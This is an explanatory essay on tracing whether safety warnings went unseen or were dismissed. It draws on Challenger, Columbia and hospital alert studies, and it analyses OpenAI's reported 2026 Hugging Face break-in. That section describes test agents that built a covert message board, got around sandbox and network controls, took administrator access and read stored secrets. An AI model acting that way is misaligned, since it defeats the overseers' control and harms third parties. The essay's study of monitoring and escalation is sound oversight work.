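# Recording whether AI safety warnings went unseen or were dismissed

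## How a warning reaches a decision, and where it can stop

A safety warning is any alert, report, message or test result that pointed to a danger before harm happened. Companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems get warnings from software that scans output, staff who test models before release, customers who complain, and employees who notice something odd. When an AI system causes harm, investigators often find that a warning existed and then need to know how far it got. It may have sat in a queue that nobody read. A junior employee may have read it and told no one, or a manager may have considered it and carried on.

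Accident researchers were studying this problem long before modern AI. According to *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008), Barry Turner reviewed 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government published over eleven years, and found that disasters develop over long periods in which people fail to notice the warning signs. Often someone had the relevant information, but it was buried in irrelevant material or surfaced only at the moment of crisis.

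### Incidents, near misses and decision-makers

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by chance or because someone intervened. Some definitions of "incident" also include near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both, and note that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions. The European Union's AI Act requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm". Keeping the two separate helps in tracing warnings, because a near miss is often a warning of a later incident.

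A warning is more than a sign of trouble. In *How to warn*, which is about governments that fail to prevent violent conflict, Meyer and Otto (2016) argue for separating signs and indications from actual warnings. The same distinction applies to software. A million stored chatbot conversations may contain every sign of a fault, but a manager has no warning to ignore until a person or a program marks one of them as dangerous.

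A decision-maker is a person or body with the authority to stop or change the activity that a warning is about, or to escalate the warning, which means referring it to someone more senior. A junior reviewer whose job includes escalating warnings is therefore a decision-maker. Most organisations have several decision-makers, one above another.

### Nine steps from source to action

Conzola and Wogalter (2001) organise the research on workplace warnings around a model of how people take in a message. A source sends the message through one or more channels to one or more receivers. Each receiver has to notice the message and pay attention to it long enough to extract the information. The next stages are comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, and motivation. The model suits a worker standing in front of a sign, but inside a company the message first has to reach a reader, who may have no power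 to act on it. Adding these organisational stages makes a sequence of nine steps.

| Step | What happens | Trace it normally leaves | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | A monitor, tester, user or employee creates a message that points to a danger | The alert, complaint or test result, with a time | A tester mentions the problem aloud and writes nothing down |
| Detection | A filter or a person picks the message out as worth attention | A score, a threshold, a severity label | The score falls just under the threshold |
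| Routing | A rule or a person chooses the recipient | The assigned team; the rule in force that day | The rule names a team that no longer exists |
| Delivery | The message arrives in an inbox, queue or pager | Server and delivery logs | The message bounces |
| Opening | A person opens it | A read receipt or an acknowledgement | It sits unread until after the harm |
| Understanding | The reader grasps what could go wrong | Often none; sometimes a reply or a question | The reader mistakes a new fault for a familiar one |
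| Assessment | The reader judges how likely and how serious the danger is | Investigation notes, a severity rating | The reader closes the ticket without checking |
| Decision | Someone with authority chooses to stop, change, escalate or carry on | A minute or sign-off with a name and a time | Everyone assumes that somebody else will decide |
| Action | Staff carry the decision out | A change log, a shutdown record | The fix comes late or covers half the cases |

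Software does much of the early work. Sidhu and colleagues describe detection in layers. Fast classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, screen a system's inputs and outputs as it runs. Slower classifiers re-examine the conversations that the first layer flagged, and others go through stored logs from time to time. All these layers generate alerts that people must check. To keep the workload manageable, they recommend ranking alerts and merging duplicates, provided the suppression rules are transparent and auditable and never hide a high-severity alert. This condition matters to an investigator because an empty inbox doesn't show whether a filter dropped an alert or no alert fired.

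Automated monitors also miss incidents. A 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. How well such a report is preserved depends on where the person wrote it.

A warning leaves fewer records as it moves from machines to people. Servers log its delivery automatically. An acknowledgement, the click or signature by which a recipient confirms having opened or accepted a warning, is almost as easy to collect, but it does not prove that the recipient understood the warning. After that, a record exists only if someone writes one.

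### Five ways it can end

A warning's outcome depends on where it stopped. A warning is *unseen* if it existed in some record but no person read it before the harm, which means it stopped at or before the step of being opened. A warning is *not passed up* if someone read it but it never reached the decision-maker in question.

An *unanswered* warning is one that reached a decision-maker but has no decision on record. Barings, the London merchant bank that collapsed in 1995, looks like a case of this. In mid-1994 its internal auditors objected that Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, ran both the front office and the back office there, and they recommended splitting the roles. Choo lists four senior executives who saw the audit. By the following February nobody had split the roles, and Leeson's unauthorised trading losses bankrupted the bank. Choo mentions no decision to reject the advice.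 The executives may have discussed it and disagreed, or never got round to it, and "unanswered" is the right label while nobody can tell which.

A *dismissed* warning is one that a decision-maker considered and decided not to act on, rightly or wrongly. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, after foam had struck its wing during launch. During the flight, engineers and managers made three separate requests for images of the damage, and the Mission Management Team cancelled all three. According to Choo, the team's members thought that foam could not critically damage the shuttle, worried about the schedule, and objected that the requests had not come through the proper channels.

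In the last outcome, a decision-maker *accepts the warning, but that person or others carry out the response badly*. In July 1985, after seals in a shuttle's booster rocket had eroded in flight, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal launch constraint on later missions. He then waived it for six flights in a row, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Such a case is hard to distinguish from dismissal, because each waiver was also a new decision to fly.

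### One label for each level

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot. One night a monitoring program flags a conversation in which the chatbot recommended twice the safe dose of a painkiller. The customer, a nurse, caught the error, so the event was a near miss. The alert goes to a reviewer, who can close alerts or escalate them. She reads it the next morning and closes it with the note "isolated error". The head of safety, the only person who can switch off dosage answers, gets a weekly list of open alerts, which no longer includes this one. A month later another customer follows similar advice and falls ill.

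The reviewer dismissed this warning. The head of safety never saw it, and the right label at that level is "not passed up", since "unseen" is for warnings that nobody read. An investigator who picks one label for the whole company will misdescribe one of the two people. The investigator therefore has to classify the warning separately at each level where somebody could have stopped the activity.

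The Challenger accident of January 1986 is the best-documented real case. NASA certified each flight at four ascending levels: contractors (Level IV), project managers (Level III), the programme manager (Level II) and the associate administrator for space flight (Level I). On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that the rubber O-rings in the rocket joints would seal poorly in the cold. The company recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Level III managers disputed the data in a long teleconference, and Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation against the views of their engineers.

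Mulloy, at Level III, testified that this was "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved". He spoke that night to Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, about bad weather where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to escalate the issue. Aldrich, and Jesse Moore at Level I, testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. So managers at Level III dismissed the warning and did not pass it up to Levels II and I.

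The testimony also shows that a warning can reach someone in a form that no longer conveys the danger. William Lucas, director of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, was outside the launch decision chain. At around five in the morning, he heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had since agreed to launch. He told the Commission that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. To classify what happened at Lucas's level, an investigator needs the words he heard, because a note saying only that he was "informed" would mislead.

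A second route upwards had failed earlier. NASA projects had to log every flight anomaly and submit it to Level II for formal closure. Aldrich checked those files after the accident and found that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no log entry existed. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problems and that the readiness reviews would prove it, but the Commission found no mention of the problems in several inches of paper.

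OpenAI's account of the July 2026 incident, in which its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, shows a similar split between on-call staff and leaders. The on-call staff investigated an alert in June and advised that the test run did not need to stop. In early July, leaders still did not know about the message board the agents had improvised.

### Why the label matters

Each outcome needs a different fix. If nobody read the alert about the painkiller, the company needs a better detector, a better routing rule or more reviewers. If the reviewer read it and closed it, a more sensitive detector would only have sent her more alerts to close. It would be more useful to ask where she sets the threshold for "isolated", whether her employer rewards her for clearing the queue, and whether she felt free to bother the head of safety. The weekly list's omission of closed alerts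 is a separate fault that needs its own fix, and it shows up only in the upper level's label.

Choo reaches a similar conclusion by looking at causes. He distinguishes blind spots, where people fail to recognise a warning because it does not fit their beliefs; risk denial, where they register it but discount it; and structural impediment, where they recognise it but rules and roles block the response. For blind spots, he recommends gathering information more widely and deliberately using other frames of reference. For risk denial, he recommends open discussion and less pressure to conform. For structural impediment, he recommends sharing more information between units, even if this creates some duplication.

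His categories do not exactly match the five outcomes. He files Columbia under structure, although the Mission Management Team considered the requests and refused them. The two differ because he is explaining why a warning failed, which takes interpretation, while the outcomes describe what happened to it, which a decent record can show. His evidence also comes from organisations where things went badly wrong, so it cannot show how often managers discount a warning and turn out to be right.

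Responsibility also depends on the label. Someone who dismissed a warning is responsible for that judgement, which should be assessed by what they knew at the time. Someone who never received the warning made no such judgement, but may still be responsible for the routing rule or staffing that kept it from them. People therefore have a motive to say that a warning never reached them, since that is easier to tell an inquiry than that they read it and disagreed. Where the steps left no record, the inquiry has little except testimony to go on. The same motive affects what people write down. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, observe that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports.

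### What incident reports leave out

Most incident reports describe the harm and its technical cause. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose is more careful than most, because it lets reporters mark a date or number as known, estimated or unknown. It has fields for the model and its version, the kinds of harm, and when the incident started, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal. Reporters can also tick suspected contributing factors, including "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps". But the template has no field for earlier warnings, who received them, or what those people decided.

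If the pharmacy chain filled in this form after the second customer fell ill, the closed alert would appear only if someone chose to mention it in the free text. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, so the first conversation would probably have left no outside record either. They want companies to preserve their approval and escalation pathways for investigators, but those pathways show only the route a warning should take. An investigator also needs a record of the route a particular warning took.

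Public databases are even further removed from that history. Dixon and Frase (2024) explain in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that the two main ones rely on members of the public to submit media reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based collections capture only a fraction of AI harms and lean towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English. An ignored alert enters such a database only if a journalist, a court or the company itself has already made it public. Dixon and Frase limit their own proposals to reports made to outside bodies, excluding bug trackers, help-desk tickets and customer complaints, where many warnings first arrive.

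## What was known inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in

On July 11, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and they kept widening their access until July 13. OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were responsible. Its technical report of August 26 describes in unusual detail the weeks before the break-in. Staff came across parts of the problem three times in that period, the first time more than six weeks before the break-in.

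Here, an agent is a language model that can run commands and use tools to finish a task. OpenAI kept these agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Many of them were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but in May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The notes grew into a message board, where agents also shared ways they had found to reach the internet. An employee who noticed either the messages or the internet access could have taken it as a warning.

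### Late May: a team sees both

The first message-board post dates from May 12. Around May 26, according to OpenAI, "an internal team observed an agent engage in message board activity" and saw instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI reports this in one sentence of a nearly 40-page document, without naming the team or describing its job. OpenAI does not say whether anyone on the team recorded the sighting, told a manager or considered stopping the run.

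Because of those gaps, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the team's members were decision-makers or researchers who happened to be reading transcripts and could only tell someone else. If they were decision-makers, it is still unknown what they decided.

Familiarity may explain the apparent lack of alarm. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its score in a way its designers did not intend, as a long-standing problem that the company is constantly patching. A team that saw an agent get around a restriction to look for an answer could have taken it for another case of reward hacking. OpenAI's published account of the incident neither confirms this explanation nor rules it out.

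The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. A team knew this, but the people who ran the response apparently did not.

### June 27: the run continues

A month later, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Responders had by then identified much of what was going on, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

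OpenAI does not say who received the advice or why it was given. The on-call staff may have been able to stop the run themselves and chosen not to, or they may have advised a research manager, who agreed or never replied. They could have reasoned that a hacking test will naturally set off hacking alerts, and so taken the alert as a sign that the test was working as planned. This is a guess, and only the on-call staff or their notes could settle it.

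The investigation also seems to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory on June 26, the day before the alert. The agents kept using that access until July 4. OpenAI writes that responders who returned to the service in July "this time" found evidence of an administrator-level compromise, which implies that the June responders had not. If so, the June responders judged the danger on partial facts, which makes them less to blame for their assessment but also suggests that their check was not thorough.

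### July 5: leaders respond to part of the problem

Late on July 4, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and responders found an unauthorised account and signs that someone or something had taken control of the whole service. They opened a security incident, took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. That day OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

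By six minutes past midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

Security staff had accepted the warning that Artifactory was compromised and acted on it quickly, but they treated it as a software flaw. According to OpenAI, the message board's existence and the significance of the communication between agents were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time.

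This sentence makes two different claims. If the board's *existence* was not apparent, nobody had told the leaders about it clearly, or at all. If only its *significance* was not apparent, they may have heard of the board and failed to see why it mattered. OpenAI's blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the board's wider implications as "not yet understood", which suggests the second reading, but then repeats the first. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote more plainly on X in August: "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

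Stuckey's "we" presumably means him and the other people running the response. It cannot mean everyone at OpenAI, because the June responders had identified the message board eight days before the July 5 alert. Some of the people running the response may still have received the June findings with details missing, for example as a closed alert about scanning that didn't mention a board. The engineers' objections reached William Lucas in a similarly reduced form before the Challenger launch. To find out, an investigator would need the June ticket and a list of the people who opened it.

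The missing information was directly relevant to the decision to restart. A patch closes one route but doesn't change what the agents have already learned, and OpenAI notes that the research agents that built the second board had been trained while the first was available. A leader who knew this on July 6 would have had good reason to ask whether the agents would look for another route. OpenAI does not name whoever approved the restart, but whoever did apparently lacked this information.

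### The week of the break-in

OpenAI's report mentions no further alert until July 19, though there were signs before then. On July 6, within twelve hours of the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. The report doesn't indicate that anyone looked at either event at the time, so neither became a warning.

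OpenAI already had monitors that might have picked them out. These monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and covered many training runs and most of OpenAI's internal coding agents. OpenAI acknowledges that they did not cover the evaluations in this incident. It calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour in past runs, so the calculation may overstate how well its monitoring would have worked in July.

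A page would also have had to change somebody's mind, which the June alert had not done.

### July 19 and 20: the connection to Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether its data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and at 17:37 they began stopping the active runs. During those five and a half hours, agents were inside OpenAI's own research systems, and at 14:43 they were reading the first of 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

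Nobody yet suspected a link to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they called the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

The July 19 alert came six days after the last of the damage at Hugging Face, so it detected that break-in only after the fact. For OpenAI's own systems it was a warning, because it came before much of that day's harm, and responders accepted it. Whether their five-and-a-half-hour response was poor depends on what they knew at each point in the afternoon, and OpenAI has published only the start and end of that period.

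### What the table of key events leaves out

The technical report ends with a table headed "Key Technical Events", which has nearly 70 rows from April 20 to July 20, each timed to the minute. The nine rows for May 26, all between 18:24 and 21:08 UTC, describe what the agents did that evening. None of them records the internal team's sighting, which OpenAI dates only to "around the same time".

The table also has no row for the June 27 alert (it skips from June 26 to June 29), the restart of evaluations on July 7, or the July 20 discovery that linked the agents to Hugging Face. Only five rows clearly describe something OpenAI's staff or tools did: opening the security incident on July 5, the rebuild on July 6, the alert and the first shutdowns on July 19, and deleting an account on July 20.

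There is an innocent explanation for some of the table's omissions. Servers time-stamp an agent's actions automatically, while a team that notices something odd may not record the exact time, and a person's judgement is hardly a "technical event". But this does not explain why the table omits the June 27 alert, which came from a monitoring tool, as did the July 19 alert that the table includes. Responders stopped the runs after the July 19 alert but let a run continue after the June 27 alert.

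Anyone who relied on the table would conclude that OpenAI first noticed trouble on July 5. The blog post's 16-entry timeline also omits both earlier warnings, and the post's text mentions the late-May sighting but not the June 27 alert. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have". Only the blog post's wording admits a failure, and neither document says whose it was.

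The report gives two accounts of what happened on July 5. In the body, a monitoring alert started the investigation, but in the table, responders noticed unusual activity while recovering the service from its outage. Both may be true, but a company deciding whether to spend money on monitoring or staff would want to know which came first.

### Who has checked this account

Almost everything above comes from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also published an analysis on August 26, but they studied the models' behaviour, not how OpenAI's staff had handled alerts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from July 7 to July 13. The late-May sighting and the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fall outside those dates. Senator Blumenthal's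 office (2026), citing The New York Times, complained in a letter that OpenAI dictated these terms.

Politicians have asked for the underlying evidence with little success. Representative Casar's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 2 that his answer to an earlier letter was insufficient and that he had failed to release the requested logs. OpenAI says its August report focuses on technical lessons and that a separate review of how it responds to such incidents is continuing.

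OpenAI's report also may not cover every relevant warning. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a different group of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. If any of them knew before July 11, the hijacking was another warning, and an investigator would have to trace it in the same way.

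### Two employees write to executives

The warnings so far were about particular events. A broader one was reported on September 29 in a New York Times investigation, which also ran as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the agents escaped, two employees emailed top executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols.

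On this account, the executives received the warning, weighed it against a release date and chose the date, which makes it a dismissed warning. The headline's word, "ignored", is fair in everyday English, but an executive who replies with a reason has not strictly ignored the message. This is the clearest dismissed warning in the case, and the only warning here known to have reached top executives before the break-in.

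The evidence has weak points. Reporters saw the employees' emails, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees themselves, who spoke anonymously. The only public date for the emails is "months before". It is also unclear whether the employees meant the tests that went wrong, although their complaint closely matches OpenAI's later admission that its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the ExploitGym runs.

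According to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), OpenAI claimed to be committed to safety and to act promptly on reported issues. As summarised, this reply neither confirms nor denies what the executives told the two employees.

Older complaints about OpenAI's security are only loosely relevant to the break-in. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes staff taking security concerns to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. An OpenAI spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively".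 The employees feared that spies or rivals could steal OpenAI's technology, not that a model might break out of a test. Their complaints are some evidence of how leaders treated security, but a definition that counted them as warnings of the Hugging Face break-in would be broad enough to include almost any criticism of a company.

### A label for each level

The table below shows which of the five outcomes applies to each warning at each level. "Incident leaders" means the people OpenAI describes as responsible for incident detection and response.

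| Warning | Who had to act | What they are known to have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-May sighting | The internal team | Nothing on the public record | Unanswered, if the team could stop the run or escalate; otherwise no label fits yet |
| Late-May sighting | Incident leaders | Did not know of the board in early July | Probably not passed up |
| June 27 alert | On-call staff | Investigated, and advised against stopping | Dismissed |
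| June 27 alert | Whoever received that advice | Nothing on the public record | Cannot tell |
| June 27 alert | Incident leaders | Did not know of the board in early July | Probably not passed up, at least as regards the board |
| July 5 alert | Incident leaders | Shut down, patched and restarted | Accepted, with an incomplete response |
| July 19 alert | Responders | Began stopping runs after five and a half hours | Accepted, but too late for Hugging Face |
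| Employees' emails | Top executives | Replied that testing had to go ahead quickly | Dismissed, on the employees' account |

Somebody read every warning in the table. The failures came later, when people had to judge the danger, tell someone more senior or decide what to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of the warnings, but only "failed to act on" is accurate.

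The table could also have more levels. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which makes recommendations to its leadership, and a Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to the technical report, both reviewed the investigation and the repairs. The report does not state whether either had heard about the May sighting or the June alert before the break-in, so neither can have a label.

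### OpenAI's changes to escalation

OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. Four parts of its plan concern people more than software, and they match the gaps in the table fairly well.

OpenAI is writing a list of *escalation triggers*, behaviours that staff must refer upwards, with a set response for each level of severity. They include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. Under this rule, the team that saw the message board in May would not have had to decide whether it was interesting enough to mention. The second part is a protocol for handling reports. It covers what employees notice as well as automated alerts, which matters because the earliest warning came from people.

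The third part specifies which teams must join a response. The fourth covers *decision rights*, meaning who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. If OpenAI had settled these in June, it could have stated in its report who received the on-call staff's advice and who allowed the evaluations to resume on July 7.

OpenAI also now wants its chain-of-thought monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run. The June alert was true, so the new rule would have required a pause.

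However, the 30-minute rule may not have applied to these alerts. OpenAI describes it in connection with its chain-of-thought monitors, and the alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from a separate cybersecurity tool. The rule also covers only the most severe alerts, so it would not have required a pause if a responder had rated the scanning as minor. If it had covered the July 19 alert and a responder had been paged at once, the pause would have been due at about 12:33 UTC, roughly two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets.

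OpenAI was also working in August on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it paged did not respond within a short time. This would help when nobody sees a warning, the one outcome that did not occur here. The system is still worth having because people can easily miss a page at three in the morning, and a run that stops by default does less harm than one that continues. However, false alarms will interrupt research. OpenAI says it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

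In September, OpenAI began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Its guidelines include a section on investigating incidents of this type. On November 9, OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. It sounds like the company-wide shutdown tool promised in the August report.

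OpenAI published a further account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18. According to a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research workloads can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop is more important for a case like this one. The team saw the internet access in late May, and an automatic stop would not have depended on the team telling anyone. The 35-second cutoff requires someone to give an order, and nobody gave one on June 27.

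The August plan does not require responders to write down why they let an activity continue, or whom they told. Under the 30-minute rule, a responder who judges an alert false can let the run continue, and OpenAI does not say what record of that decision would be kept. If the responder was wrong, an investigator could again have a time-stamped alert but no explanation of what followed.

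## How hospitals track whether an alert was opened and acted on

Hospitals face a smaller version of OpenAI's problem every day. For example, a radiologist flags a shadow on a patient's lung scan, and a month later nobody has booked a second scan. The hospital then has to find out whether the patient's doctor never saw the result, saw it and forgot, or decided the shadow was harmless.

Much of this information is in the electronic health record, the software in which clinicians write notes and order tests, but it is stored in separate places. When the software sends an alert about an abnormal result, it logs the time and the recipient, and it logs another entry when the recipient clicks on the alert. Follow-up, such as a repeat scan or a call to the patient, appears elsewhere in the patient's chart as an order or a note if the doctor recorded it, often with no link to the alert.

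Without software that logs clicks, it is hard to establish even whether someone opened an alert. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* (2020) reports that an Australian emergency department had documented evidence of acknowledgement for only 70.6% of 1,654 radiology reports in the month before it introduced electronic acknowledgement.

### What happened to 1,196 imaging alerts

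*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) traced alerts from sending to follow-up at a veterans' clinic in Houston and its five satellite clinics. Between November 2007 and June 2008, the clinics did 123,638 scans and X-rays, and radiologists marked 1,196 as abnormal and needing action. Each of these results produced an alert in a window that the clinician saw on logging in. The alert disappeared when somebody clicked on it, or after two weeks if nobody did.

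The researchers counted an alert as acknowledged if any recipient opened it within those two weeks. A reviewer who did not know which alerts had been opened then searched each patient's chart for follow-up within four weeks. If the chart showed none, the researchers phoned the clinician.

| | Timely follow-up | No timely follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 908 | 71 | 979 |
| Not opened | 196 | 21 | 217 |
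| Total | 1,104 | 92 | 1,196 |

Clinicians left 18.1% of the alerts unopened, and 7.7% of all alerts had no timely follow-up. Clinicians failed to follow up in time on 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Only 21 of the failures involved unopened alerts, too few to rule out a modest benefit from opening them. The other 71 of the 92 failures involved alerts that clinicians had opened, so a hospital that checked only unopened alerts would have missed more than three-quarters of its failures. The same team had made that mistake in earlier work, when it counted only unopened alerts and put the failure rate at about 4%.

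Whether an alert was opened is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone dealt with it. Nine in ten of the unopened alerts concerned patients who got timely follow-up anyway. A clinician could read the radiologist's report in the chart without opening the alert, so an alert logged as "unacknowledged" was not necessarily unseen. Trainees, who spent at most a day in clinic every two weeks, left about half of their alerts unopened. Where the chart showed a response to one of these unopened alerts, the trainee had made it in 34 cases and a colleague in 40.

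The reviewers found no follow-up on record for 131 alerts. They judged that 20 of these needed none, for instance because the patient was already being treated. They phoned about the other 111 to ask whether the clinician had acted without recording it or had deliberately decided to do nothing. The calls explained 19 of these, leaving 92 failures. In the chart, a forgotten result looked the same as a deliberate decision not to act, so without the calls both would have counted as unanswered warnings.

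Most of the 92 were probably not deliberate decisions. Within a week of the call, clinicians had taken the appropriate action in half of them. Nine months after the tests, 26 had led to a new diagnosis, and 11 of those were cancer.

Recipients left 24% of alerts sent to two people unopened, compared with 12% of alerts sent to one, even though an alert sent to two people counted as opened if either of them clicked on it. Alerts sent to two people also had about twice the odds of missing timely follow-up. Singh and colleagues suspect that each recipient assumed the other would respond, and seven of the clinicians they phoned said without being asked that follow-up was someone else's responsibility. However, the second alert went out only when a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in had ordered the test, and those patients may be harder to follow up in any case.

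When the radiologist also spoke to a clinician, follow-up failed for only 3 of 206 alerts, compared with 84 of 745 when the software alert was the only communication. Radiologists probably spoke to clinicians only about the most urgent findings, so the conversation itself may explain little of the difference.

The study's main recommendations were that each hospital should decide who is responsible for acting on a result, and that an alert should stay on the screen until a clinician signs a statement of what they did. The software would then record the clinician's response as well as the click.

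Seventeen years later, some hospitals still record only the acknowledgement click in a usable form. *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,639 critical laboratory results at a large Chinese hospital. Staff acknowledged them in a median of 35 seconds, and 94.57% within 15 minutes. The researchers had considered studying what clinicians did next, but the hospital's systems did not record it consistently enough. They also included only records with an acknowledgement time, so any result that nobody acknowledged would be missing from the figures.

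### Making doctors give a reason

Other alerts interrupt a clinician during a task. If a doctor prescribes penicillin and the software finds a penicillin allergy in the patient's chart, a box appears, and the doctor must cancel the order or override the alert. Many systems also require a reason, chosen from a list or typed in. The resulting record should include who decided to carry on, when and why, which are missing from OpenAI's account of the June 27 alert.

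Overrides are common and often correct. Across about two million outpatient medication orders, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 52.6%. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate, with the share ranging from 12% for kidney function alerts to 92% for allergy alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) sampled overrides of alerts about dangerous drug combinations from the 62 clinicians who overrode them most often. Even in this group, reviewers considered 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate. An override shows that someone dismissed a warning, but an investigator has to check the patient's chart to judge whether that was a mistake.

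The reasons prescribers give for overriding alerts are often uninformative. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) found in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that prescribers at a university hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they received in 2023. The most common reason, given for 42.8% of overrides, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", although these were allergy alerts. Another 29.1% had "Chart Review: No action". Physicians told the researchers informally that they could anticipate false alerts and would pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

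Some doctors may have chosen inaccurate reasons partly because the list didn't include their real one. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug at that hospital, in most of those cases after staff recorded the allergy. That is a good reason to prescribe it again, but it isn't among the nine reasons reported in the paper.

Typed reasons vary in how useful they are. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for people with chronic kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times in a trial across 15 primary care clinics, and to get past it, doctors had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. Some typed comments would be very useful to an investigator, such as a note that the patient had previously had anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction),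 or "Not PCP", meaning that someone else was the patient's primary care physician. Another comment was only "x", which gives no reason for the override.

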